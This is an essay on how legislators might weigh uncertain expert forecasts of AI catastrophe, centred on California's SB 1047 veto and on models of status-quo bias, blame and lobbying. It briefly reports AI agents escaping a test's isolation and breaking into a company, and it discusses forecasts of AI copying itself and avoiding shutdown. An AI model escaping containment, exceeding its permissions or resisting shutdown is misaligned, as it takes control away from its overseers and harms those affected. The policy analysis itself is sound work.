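The wording of a question greatly affects the answers. The same researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098. The two events sound nearly identical, and nobody has fully explained the 56-year gap. Wording can probably shift estimates of the probability of extinction too.

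The choice of respondents affects the figures just as much. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's mean answer to a close variant of the extinction question was 50.5 per cent. People who choose to attend such an event are a poor guide to what AI researchers think, and a committee's witnesses can be similarly unrepresentative.

The surveys establish that many AI researchers take catastrophe seriously, including many with no connection to campaigns about it, but not that the chance is 10 per cent. The researchers also don't agree on what policy should follow from their worries. When asked what global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one.

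### Why the experts differ

In April and May 2023 FRI tried to find out why by bringing together 22 people who disagreed. It published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The "concerned" participants, all specialists in AI or its risks, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The "sceptical" participants, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups read each other's arguments, discussed them, and together looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

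The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved much towards the other. The participants then searched for a "crux", a question that would resolve by 2030 and could bring them closer. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the roughly 20-point gap between the groups. Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

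Evidence related to that crux emerged in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents escaped the isolation that a cybersecurity test was supposed to impose and broke into the company Hugging Face. But breaking into a company is different from surviving outside its owner's control, so a sceptic could fairly say the question remains open.

FRI concluded that confusion was not the main cause of the stalemate, because the groups seemed to understand each other's arguments. They largely agreed about what would happen by 2030 but disagreed about the longer run, including how soon AI would exceed human abilities and whether people would notice trouble in time to respond. The sceptics started from the observation that drastic changes are rare and usually slower than enthusiasts expect, while the concerned group started from the arrival of something more capable than people and asked why it would stay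 under control. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 per cent. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, which is a large part of what a legislator has to judge.

Researchers who build AI are divided on similar lines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers at companies and universities about whether AI systems could improve their own successors faster and faster. They disagreed about how likely this was, when it might happen and how dangerous it would be. Anyone who expects it to happen will assume that laws and safeguards have less time to catch up.

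A low estimate may also assume that governments will act. Some members of FRI's 2026 panel doubted that a disaster would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. The median panellist gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030. A legislator who opposes new laws because forecasts are low may therefore be relying on forecasters who expected such laws to pass. Witnesses should say whether their estimates assume current law or laws they expect in the future.

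### Should these numbers inform policy at all?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who write about exaggerated claims for AI, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such estimates. They start from the premise that a legitimate government owes people reasons when it restricts their freedom, so a forecaster whose number supports a restriction has to be able to justify that number. They see three ways to do so.

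Forecasters can reason from past cases, as insurers do, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Substitutes such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution provide no evidence about whether people could lose control of a superintelligent machine.

A forecaster can also calculate a risk from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they can estimate how likely one is by extrapolating from the thousands of small impacts they have observed, because they know how frequency falls as size rises. Nobody has comparable equations for the inventions and political choices that AI risk depends on.

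That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a pessimistic expert's estimate of the risk was at least 100 times an optimistic superforecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from this gap that the forecasters were guessing.

People often trust a forecaster because of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that records can't help with forecasts of catastrophe. Forecaster F always knows the true probability of an event. Forecaster G knows it too but never goes below 1 per cent, so G rates a one-in-a-million danger as one in a hundred. F is the better forecaster, but because G errs only on events that hardly ever happen, it would take about a hundred million predictions to be 95 per cent sure of F outscoring G under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Combining many forecasts doesn't solve the problem if the forecasters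 share a bias, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that people who take up AI safety or forecasting are unusually worried to begin with.

The argument is convincing against anyone who presents 10 per cent as a measurement. It is less convincing as advice to a legislator, who has to vote either way. Suppose a law would cost $1 billion and prevent one in ten catastrophes that would each cost $500 billion. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the law, the expected benefit is:

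*p* × 0.1 × $500 billion = *p* × $50 billion

The benefit exceeds the cost when *p*, the chance of catastrophe, is above 2 per cent. A member who accepts the other figures and votes no on grounds of cost is treating that chance as below 2 per cent, even if she refuses to name a number. If she doubts that the law would prevent one catastrophe in ten, we can't infer from her vote that she puts the chance below 2 per cent.

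In a comment on Marcus's newsletter, a contributor to a project that models AI risk similarly argues that an estimate of doom matters only in relation to a particular decision, and that the first step is to find the probability at which the decision would change. For some laws, a legislator only has to judge whether the chance is above or below 2 per cent, which is easier than choosing between 8 and 12 per cent.

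For *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology asked American national security professionals to compare the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe with the risk they would tolerate in the pursuit of global AI leadership. A majority put the risk at or above their tolerance, but that majority includes both people who find the risk just acceptable and people who find it too high. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, also supported the survey. Even with these limitations, the comparison is more useful to a legislator than a probability alone.

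Governments do act on personal probabilities. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, President Obama's advisers put the chance that he was there at between about 40 and 95 per cent. Obama had no reference class of similar cases to estimate from, and treated it as roughly an even bet. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a single raid differs from a law that restricts the public for years, and they would be right that a government owes the public more explanation for such a law. But leaving a technology unrestricted also exposes people to a risk they did not choose.

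Aryeh Englander raised this objection in a comment on AI Snake Oil, where the essay appeared. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictive policies are unnecessary or would make matters worse. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he was happy to support policies that make sense across a range of estimates. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that stated probabilities let others check who predicts AI progress well. Forecasts of progress can be checked because results arrive every few months, but people who predict benchmark results well may not be good at estimating the risk of extinction.

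### Choosing whom to believe

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use to choose between rival experts: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, qualified outsiders' assessments of them (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

Someone who can't judge a technical argument can still see whether an expert answers objections or avoids them, though fluent speakers tend to look better in debate than they deserve. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says that an AI much smarter than today's could trick a person into making a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that making a virus takes so many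 exact steps in the right order that the attempt would probably fail. A legislator can see that Xing is describing the difficulty of the work, while Larsen assumes a system clever enough to overcome it. She then knows what they disagree about, but she still can't tell whether such a system is coming.

Counting experts helps only if they reached their views independently. Suppose each of three experts is right 70 per cent of the time, and the two possible answers seemed equally likely beforehand. If all three agree independently, the odds that they are right are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93 per cent. If two of them copied the third, the probability is still 70 per cent. Both camps in the AI debate contain people who trained together, read the same essays and work for the same few employers, so a petition with a thousand signatures may represent far fewer than a thousand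 independent judgements.

Legislators can't rely on credentials to decide which experts to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the same body of work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio think AI might destroy humanity, while LeCun has called such fears an illusion. Expertise in designing neural networks also doesn't make anyone an authority on wars, laboratories or how governments respond to emergencies.

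A company may play down a danger to avoid regulation, or play it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful. Researchers whose careers depend on AI safety have reason to think the subject important. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, in a series of interviews with current and former staff of the big laboratories, told viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory paid her. A legislator should give less weight to testimony that serves the speaker's interest and more to testimony that goes against it, but this seldom settles the disagreement about AI.

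Goldman thought track records were the most promising way for laypeople to judge experts. They can't check an astronomer's equations, but they can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Predictions of AI catastrophe haven't been tested this way. The nearest substitute is the record of forecasts about AI progress, and researchers as a group have predicted slower progress than occurred. In 2022 they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2059. That date moved to 2047 in 2023 and to 2042 in the latest survey. This record is a reason to distrust anyone who rules out rapid progress, but it doesn't show that rapid progress would end in disaster.

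### Averaging, testing many futures, and recording disagreement

A legislator who can't choose between experts might average their forecasts. Averages are often more accurate than individual forecasts because separate errors cancel out, but the result depends on the method. FRI's two groups gave 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent, for which the ordinary average is about 10 per cent. Forecasters often prefer to convert each figure to odds, multiply them and take the square root, which gives about 1.7 per cent. The larger figure dominates the ordinary average, whereas a tenfold difference between small probabilities has a substantial effect on the second result.

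The ordinary average has a clear meaning for somebody who doesn't know which group to believe. A member who gives the concerned group one chance in ten of being right, and the sceptics the other nine, should put the danger at:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

That is almost 18 times the sceptics' figure, so a member who mostly agrees with them can still have reason to worry. But the result depends on the groups' original guesses and on the one-in-ten weight, which she has to choose herself. Averaging also doesn't remove a bias that every expert on a panel shares.

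Robust decision making is a way to choose a policy without first fixing the probabilities of different outcomes. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a proposed policy in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it until it performs acceptably in as many futures as possible. The US Bureau of Reclamation used this approach to study the water supply of the Colorado River, whose future flow nobody could predict.

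One measure that analysts use is "regret", the difference between how a policy turns out and how the best available policy would have turned out in the same future. In this invented example, the first two columns of figures show total costs, including the cost of the law itself:

| Policy | Cost if the danger is small | Cost if it is large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law | 0 | 100 | 65 |
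| Light law | 5 | 60 | 25 |
| Strict law | 30 | 35 | 30 |

If the danger is large, the strict law does best, at 35, so having no law brings a regret of 65. The light law never does best, but its largest regret is smaller than any other option's, which makes it attractive to a legislature that can't agree on the danger.

The example also shows why the method is hard to apply to AI. If the light law barely works and costs 95 when the danger is large, its regret rises to 60 and the strict law looks safer. If the large danger is a hundred times worse, so that the three costs become 10,000, 6,000 and 3,500, the strict law is clearly better. Experts disagree about both how well a light law would work and how bad the danger could be. Engineers can model how a reservoir behaves in a drought, but nobody has a tested model of how a safety audit changes the chance of an AI disaster. Robust decision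 making can still show a committee which assumptions its preferred bill depends on, but it can't settle whether extinction should be among the futures considered.

Scientific panels instead report how much the experts know and how far they agree. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90 per cent and "unlikely" as no more than 33 per cent. It rates its confidence separately, based on the quality of the evidence and the agreement among scientists. This matters because a finding with low confidence may still describe a probable event.

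Climate scientists can use this scale because they have long records and many models to compare. It would give extinction from AI a "low confidence" label, which a hurried reader could mistake for "low risk". The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, mostly describes the disagreement in words. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, reported that some experts thought loss of human control over AI was implausible within several years, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to need attention. A legislator who reads this knows that no single witness speaks for the field, but she still has to decide how much weight each view deserves.

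### The experts on SB 1047

California's legislators faced this problem in August 2024, when some of the best-known people in AI took opposite sides on SB 1047. Hinton, Bengio, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, were wary of the technology and wrote to the state's leaders in support of the bill. The opponents, who were wary of the law itself, included Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford professor whose ImageNet collection of labelled pictures helped start the deep-learning boom; Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team; and LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta.

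The bill's supporters thought the next generation of AI could pose severe risks if companies developed it carelessly. They also thought the bill required very little of developers, since they would assess the risks themselves and wouldn't need a licence or government permission to train or release a model.

Li argued mainly about the bill, and her objections didn't depend on catastrophe being impossible. Writing in *Fortune*, she supported AI governance in principle but said that holding developers responsible for other people's misuse would make them defensive. She also said the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from publishing open models, which would hurt the universities that depend on them. She complained, too, that the bill ignored harms such as bias and deepfakes.

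LeCun disagreed with the bill's supporters mainly about the danger. He said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk promoted by a few think tanks, and he also predicted terrible effects on AI research. Someone who is sure the danger is imaginary will think almost any burden the bill imposes is unjustified.

Ng's argument about the bill also depended on a view about how AI causes harm. He wanted the state to regulate applications instead of the underlying technology, and compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. The comparison works well if harm comes from what people choose to do with a model. But motors don't pursue goals, so it fits poorly with one of the harms SB 1047 listed, serious damage by a model acting with little human oversight. Ng had doubted such scenarios for years, and in 2015 he compared the fear of killer robots to worrying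 about overpopulation on Mars.

Legislators could have checked some of these claims without settling the rest:

| Claim | What it was about | What a committee could do |
|---|---|---|
| Future models could enable or cause mass casualties | Danger | Ask for test results and for the assumptions behind each forecast |
| Developers would have to shut down copies they no longer control | The bill | Read the text, which in its final form exempted those copies |
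| University research would suffer | The bill | Count the academic projects above the cost thresholds, and ask companies whether they would stop publishing models |
| The state should regulate uses and leave models alone | Both | Ask who could stop each listed harm, the developer or the user |

Checking the shutdown claim took careful reading more than technical expertise. The claim about universities was harder to assess. Few if any universities could spend enough to reach the bill's cost thresholds, so it would have had little direct effect on them. But Li was concerned that companies would stop sharing models with universities, and nobody could know in advance whether they would.

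Goldman's test of interests also helps more with claims about the bill than with claims about the danger. LeCun's employer published open models and opposed SB 1047, Li had recently co-founded an AI company, and Ng ran a fund that invests in AI start-ups. Hinton had left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. These facts give a legislator reason to check the opponents' claims about costs, which can be checked. They don't help much in deciding whether Hinton or LeCun is right about extinction, because LeCun sincerely defended his view for years and Hinton could be independent but wrong.

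A committee could have learned more by asking each witness to argue from the other side's estimate. Li could have said whether she would accept the bill's burdens on open research if the chance of a mass-casualty event were 10 per cent and, if not, what she would change in the bill. Hinton could have said whether he would still support the same duties if the chance were one in a thousand.

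## Why does uncertainty push politicians towards the status quo?

Politicians who are unsure what a bill would do often leave the law as it is. Their caution about the law can leave the public exposed to a technology whose effects are just as uncertain. They do this partly because of how people weigh uncertain outcomes and partly because of how voters assign blame. Critics of the SB 1047 veto blame lobbying and ambition more than uncertainty.

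### The cost of an uncertain outcome

The standard model comes from Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*. They separate a law from its consequences. A legislature chooses a policy, *p*, but cares about the outcome, *x*, which also depends on a shock, ω, that nobody can foresee:

*x* = *p* + ω

One of their examples is farm income. Congress sets the subsidy, but what farmers end up earning also depends on income from other sources.

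Each politician in the model has an ideal outcome and suffers a loss equal to the square of the distance from it. Missing by 2 units costs 4 and missing by 4 costs 16, so large mistakes weigh much more than small ones. Averaging over all the values that ω might take gives:

expected loss = (expected distance from the ideal)² + variance

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the outcomes could spread. A higher variance makes a bill less appealing to a politician, even when its average outcome is exactly what they want.

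Suppose a governor believes that, without a new law, the outcome will be exactly 2 units from his ideal. He expects a bill to achieve his ideal on average, but with a standard deviation of 2.5 units.

| Option | Expected distance | Standard deviation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, treated as known | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bill | 0 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Status quo, treated as uncertain | 2 | 2 | 8 |

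If he treats the status quo as known, he vetoes the bill, because its expected loss is 6.25 and the status quo's is only 4. If he accepts that a future without the law is uncertain too, with a standard deviation of 2, the status quo's expected loss rises to 8 and he signs. Any standard deviation above 1.5 would change his mind.

In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, uncertainty gives the status quo no advantage when nobody has inside information. The same shock hits both the status quo and the bill, so its variance cancels out when the legislature compares them. The legislature then picks the policy it expects to land closer to its ideal.

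Nobody knows how dangerous the next frontier AI models will be, and that uncertainty remains whether or not a bill passes. Doubts about whether audits work, or whether developers would leave the state, apply only to the bill. A politician who counts both kinds of doubt against the bill makes the status quo look safer than it is.

The result also depends on squaring the distance. If the governor thought a miss of 4 was only twice as bad as a miss of 2, and the possible outcomes followed a bell curve, the bill's expected loss would be 1.99, compared with 2 for the known status quo, and he would be nearly indifferent. The model produces a clear veto only for someone who considers large misses disproportionately bad.

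Gilligan and Krehbiel were mainly interested in who knows what. In their model, a committee can find out the value of ω with some effort, but the full chamber may not trust what it then proposes. An agriculture committee that wants higher farm incomes has a reason to understate what farmers will earn without help. If the chamber can amend freely, and its ideal differs from the committee's by at least a quarter of the range of possible shocks, the chamber learns nothing from the committee's bill. A committee that expects this has no reason to study the subject.

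An experiment suggests that legislators can learn even from advisers they have reason to distrust. *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees* (2018) reports a laboratory test of Gilligan and Krehbiel's 1989 model, in which two committee members advise a legislature. Even biased members gave useful information and improved the legislature's decisions.

A governor also depends on other people's knowledge, though he can only accept or reject a finished bill. Legislators spent months on SB 1047, but according to KQED's *California Blinks*, Senator Wiener said Governor Newsom's office did not engage with his office while the bill was in the legislature. If so, Newsom passed up a chance to reduce his uncertainty before the bill reached him.

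### Settling for a flawed policy

The status quo is arguably better known than the alternatives, because people already live with it. Callander (2008) models this idea in *Searching for Good Policies*. Voters and candidates can see what the current policy produces, but they are less sure about an untried policy the further it is from anything they have tried. Callander represents this uncertainty with Brownian motion, the jagged random path physicists use to describe a drifting particle.

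In slightly simplified notation, let *s* be the distance between the current outcome and the ideal, and *d* the size of a change in policy. Each unit of change improves the outcome by μ on average and adds σ² to the variance. The expected loss from a change is then:

(*s* − μ*d*)² + σ²*d*

Voters keep the status quo whenever its distance from their ideal, *s*, is no greater than σ² ÷ 2μ. In his simulations Callander sets μ to 1 and σ² to 4, so the cut-off is 2. A status quo 2 units from the ideal, like the governor's above, is exactly at the cut-off, so voters keep it. A change of size *d* would bring an expected loss of (2 − *d*)² + 4*d*, or 4 + *d*², which is always more than the loss of 4 from doing nothing. Everyone can see that the policy is flawed, but no change looks worth the risk.

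When the status quo is 5 units from the ideal, doing nothing brings a loss of 25, and voters do experiment. The best change is 3 units, with an expected loss of 16. Moving the full 5 units would bring an expected loss of 20, because the last 2 units add more loss through uncertainty than they remove by bringing policy closer to the ideal. Uncertainty therefore makes reforms smaller as well as blocking them.

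A failed reform can also stop voters from trying others. Suppose the change of 3 units goes badly and the outcome lands 8 units from the ideal. The best new attempt from there has an expected loss of 28, so voters return to the original policy, which has a loss of 25, and stay with it, even though they were unwilling to accept it one election earlier. Callander ran 10,000 simulations for each of a range of starting points and found that policymaking got stuck in 17 to 50 per cent of them, depending on the starting point.

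In the simulations, voters who started with a barely unacceptable policy often ended up worse off than voters who started with a terrible one, because they stopped changing policy sooner. Those who started with a barely unacceptable policy made about 1.5 changes on average, compared with about 4 for those with the worst starting point.

In the published version of *Searching for Good Policies*, Callander (2011) stresses that policy can get stuck at arbitrarily bad outcomes without any institution blocking change. Nobody in his model lobbies, lies or has secret information either. But the voters ignore the future completely, so they put no value on what an experiment would teach them. Policy would get stuck less often if they were a little more patient.

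Callander's model also fits AI poorly because it assumes that a given policy always produces the same outcome, so voters who return to an old policy know what they will get. Having no frontier AI law is the same policy on paper in 2026 as it was in 2024, but AI systems are far more capable now. A politician who relies on past experience of the status quo is therefore drawing on experience with weaker systems.

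### Blame

Both models assume that politicians care about outcomes, but politicians also care about who gets blamed for them. Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that they care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters are more sensitive to losses than to gains. Elections for American governors fit this pattern, since a rise in unemployment markedly lowers an incumbent's expected vote share, while a fall does little to raise it.

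An invented example shows how this bias turns uncertainty into reluctance. Suppose a bill is equally likely to benefit a state by 10 units or harm it by 6, an average gain of 2. If voters count harm double, the politician responsible can expect:

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 12 = −1

Now suppose the bill's effects are more uncertain, with an even chance of a gain of 20 or a loss of 16. The average gain is still 2, but the politician's expectation falls to −6. A bill with more uncertain effects therefore has to do more good on average before it is politically safe to support.

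Voters probably punish politicians less severely for harm that a missing law could have prevented than for harm caused by political action, because people tend to judge harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. If voters punished both equally, the same calculation would also count against inaction. In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron reported that people were reluctant to vaccinate a hypothetical child if the vaccine could kill, even when the disease was much more likely to do so.

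Harm from passing a law is also easier to trace to a politician than harm from vetoing one. A company that leaves California can name the law that made it leave. After an AI-enabled attack, the public could blame the attacker, the developer or Congress before anyone thought of a veto from several years earlier. A large enough disaster would make the veto easier to trace, because reporters would look for it.

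Legislators can share the blame for a law. Seventy-eight members voted for the final text of SB 1047, and if the law had damaged the industry, each could have pointed to the other 77 or to the governor who signed it. Newsom had to decide alone. In California, a bill becomes law if the governor neither signs nor vetoes it in time, so a simple preference for inaction can't explain his veto. Blame can explain it only if he expected more blame for letting the law change than for blocking the change.

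Weaver lists several ways politicians avoid blame: keeping an issue off the agenda, finding a scapegoat, leaving the decision to someone else and joining whichever side is winning. In the Assembly, 16 of the 80 seats had no recorded vote on the final text of SB 1047. A bill needs 41 votes to pass there, so not voting helps to defeat it without going on record against it. Some of those members were probably just absent. A member could also vote for a bill to please its supporters while expecting the governor to veto it and take the blame, but vote totals don't show whether anyone did this.

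In a 2013 Brookings paper, Weaver described a "blame trap" in American politics. Politicians blame their opponents to keep their own supporters and win over undecided voters. Because a bill can be stopped at so many points, the usual result is stalemate, which makes the public more cynical and the next round of blame more believable. This describes Congress better than California in 2024, where SB 1047 passed the legislature before the governor vetoed it.

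### Experiments on elected politicians

In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested some of these tendencies by giving members of parliament in Belgium, Canada and Israel a series of decisions and comparing their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The figures come from the study's supplement, *Supporting Materials for "Non-Representative Representatives"*.

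| Decision | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the economic plan described as the status quo | 67% | 64% |
| Voted to extend a loan programme that had missed its target | 84% | 71% |
| Took a gamble when the options were described as gains | 41% | 36% |
| Took a gamble when the options were described as losses | 80% | 71% |

In the status quo experiment, 377 politicians and 4,375 citizens chose between two economic plans. One offered 3 per cent growth with a 3 per cent budget deficit, and the other offered 5 per cent growth with a 5 per cent deficit. The researchers randomly chose which plan to describe as current policy. If that label made no difference, about half of the participants would have chosen the plan described as current policy, but 67 per cent of politicians did. Politicians' support for the low-growth plan was 69 per cent when it was the status quo and 34 per cent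 when it was the alternative.

Sheffer and colleagues' data suggest that politicians are about as biased towards the status quo as other people, and that holding office doesn't remove the bias. The researchers conclude that the bias is stronger in politicians, but the gap between 67 and 64 per cent is within the margin of error. Most of that gap comes from 74 Canadian politicians, of whom 76 per cent chose the status quo, compared with 60 per cent of Canadian citizens. In Belgium, politicians chose it slightly less often than the public did.

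The study also gives some evidence that fear of blame does not explain the bias. The researchers made some participants more politically accountable for the decision. If fear of blame drives people to the status quo, those participants should have chosen it more often. They chose it 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheffer (2019), in *Political Accountability, Legislator Gender, and the Status Quo Bias*, found that this average combined opposite reactions. With more accountability, women in the sample moved towards the status quo and men moved away from it. Fear of blame may therefore make some politicians cautious about change and others eager to be seen acting.

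Both plans came with exact figures for growth and the deficit, so the experiment measured attachment to the status quo label. It suggests that politicians lean towards the status quo even when they know what a bill would do, but it didn't test how much uncertainty adds to that preference.

The loan decision shows that an existing law can benefit from this attachment. Participants read that the government had put $500 million into loans for small businesses five years earlier and had recovered only $450 million or, in another version, $300 million. Officials now wanted another $100 million, which they predicted would recover the rest. Large majorities of both groups agreed, but politicians agreed more often. An AI law with disappointing results might survive for the same reason, so its opponents have a strong incentive to stop it before it passes.

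In one experiment, 154 politicians chose between a certain result and a risky one in an imagined disease outbreak. The share who took the risk nearly doubled when researchers described the same options as losses instead of gains. Politicians evidently don't have a fixed dislike of uncertainty. By analogy, a governor who sees the AI industry as a success to protect may avoid an untested law, while one who thinks the situation is already getting out of control may be willing to try it.

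### Lobbying, donors and ambition

Both sides lobbied Newsom during the month he had to decide on SB 1047. The bill's opponents included Meta, OpenAI and several Democratic members of Congress, among them Nancy Pelosi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*. The group Chamber of Progress released an AI-generated rock song urging a veto. Elon Musk, the Center for AI Safety and the newspaper's editorial board supported the bill. More than 125 actors, directors and other people in entertainment signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

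The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, told KQED that the largest technology companies had become so rich and powerful that few American politicians seemed willing to oppose them. On this view, the governor made his decision for other reasons, and his doubts about the bill were a respectable way to explain it.

The public record is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it. Neither KQED nor the Los Angeles Times linked the veto to a particular donation. The industry was also divided. Wiener had amended the bill on advice from companies including Anthropic, whose co-founder Jack Clark called the final version "a promising first step". Companies lobby against most bills that would cost them money, including many that governors sign, so lobbying before a veto is weak evidence that it caused the veto. Better evidence would be a pattern across many bills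 of governors vetoing those their donors opposed and signing equally uncertain ones their donors accepted.

Newsom himself gave some support to the lobbying theory. He told the Los Angeles Times that SB 1047 was unusual because "it depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. This means he was probably close to undecided, which is when lobbying can make the most difference.

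Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that many people in Sacramento, himself included, lacked the technical capacity to predict how the bill would affect the industry. They also heard many people in the industry call it dangerous. "Not really knowing 100%, maybe the safer step is just vetoing," he said. Kousser was speculating about what officials thought, but his account explains why lobbying might work especially well on a subject like AI.

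In the squared-loss model, suppose the governor believes that a bill would be right on average, but that its outcome has a standard deviation of 1.5. Its expected loss is 2.25, less than the 4 he attributes to the status quo, so he plans to sign. Lobbyists then persuade him that the effects could be much better or much worse, which raises the standard deviation to 2.5. The expected loss rises to 6.25 and he vetoes the bill, even though he still believes that it would be right on average. Opponents therefore don't have to prove that a bill would do harm if they can make its effects seem unpredictable enough. Supporters can make the status quo seem more unpredictable too, by describing what might happen without a law, as Hinton, Bengio and others did for SB 1047.

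Newsom's ambitions are harder to assess. He was in his second term and couldn't run for governor again, but as Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) note, what officeholders fear losing depends on their career goals. KQED reported speculation that a politician with presidential hopes might not want to antagonise people who profit from AI. Kousser thought Newsom was also considering how people would judge him in five or ten years. That concern could favour signing, since a governor who vetoed a safety bill before a disaster would look very bad afterwards.

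### The reasons other governors gave

Vetoes of other AI bills offer a rough test of how much uncertainty matters. In March 2025 Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia vetoed HB 2094, which would have regulated "high-risk" AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. He said it would discourage investment and new jobs, particularly burden small firms, and duplicate existing laws on discrimination and privacy. He also argued that its rigid framework didn't suit such a fast-moving industry. That last objection is about uncertainty, because he was assuming that nobody can say what the rules would apply to in a few years. His other objections were about drawbacks he predicted with some confidence.

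Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, vetoed HB26-1210 in 2026. The bill would have stopped companies from using personal data gathered by surveillance to set individual prices and wages. KUNC's *Polis vetoes "surveillance pricing," arbitration and plastic waste reduction bills* (2026) reports that Polis called it too broad because it would cover any technology that incidentally influenced a price and would punish discounts as well as increases. He also thought it redundant because he had recently signed a law requiring disclosure when AI systems help make important decisions about people. He objected to what he expected the bill to do and did not claim to be unsure of its effects.

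In 2026, New York's legislature almost unanimously passed a bill to require generative AI services to warn users that their output "may be inaccurate". Its two sponsors introduced it after Meta's AI falsely described sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them. Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it later that year. According to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*, she objected that it applied the same rule to all generative AI, including artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and that it might violate constitutional protections for speech.

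There was little technical uncertainty in that case. AI systems plainly make mistakes, and ChatGPT already displayed a warning of the kind the bill required. But Hochul couldn't predict how a court would rule. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill and warned of the same constitutional problem, so her stated reason overlapped with their argument. Perhaps they persuaded her, or perhaps the problem was real and her own lawyers saw it too.

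The three governors' most common complaint was that the bills were too broad, and none mainly argued that the danger was too uncertain to justify a law. Breadth is connected to uncertainty because a broad law applies to many situations its drafters haven't considered, which makes its effects harder to predict than those of a narrow one. Similarly, a larger change in Callander's model has a wider range of possible outcomes. But a governor can also know exactly what a broad bill would do and still think it covers too much. These statements can't establish what motivated the governors, because veto messages are written to persuade, and a governor influenced by a donor wouldn't say so in one.

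Governors also sign bills with uncertain effects. In 2024, the year he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed 17 bills on generative AI. Most dealt with specific problems, so a mistake in any of them would have done limited damage. Polis signed a much broader law the same year, Colorado's SB 24-205 on high-risk AI systems, while publicly stating his reservations about its effect on the industry. Because the law wasn't due to take effect until February 2026, he could sign it without accepting all the consequences of its text, and he urged legislators to improve it before then.

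Earlier in 2026, Hochul imposed a temporary moratorium on large data centres, a much larger step than requiring a warning label. She did so without waiting for the legislature, although the effects on investment and jobs were hard to predict. Polls showed that voters were deeply sceptical of data centres, and she made the moratorium central to her re-election campaign. Uncertainty did not stop her when voters seemed more likely to blame her for the data centres than for the moratorium.

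## What is the case for vetoing a bill when the risk is uncertain?

A veto can rest on good reasons even if lobbying or ambition also influenced the governor. The case for vetoing SB 1047 rests on caution about the law, so someone who thinks frontier AI is dangerous can still accept it. The most persuasive arguments concern what the bill would have achieved, and the least persuasive is that the absence of a past catastrophe suggests safety.

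### Newsom's reasons

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, criticised both the evidence behind the bill and its design.

Newsom refused to settle for a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He did not define the phrase, but it presumably means a study of how fast capabilities have grown and where they are heading. He did not commission such a study until the day of the veto, when he asked Fei-Fei Li and other experts to help produce one, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024).

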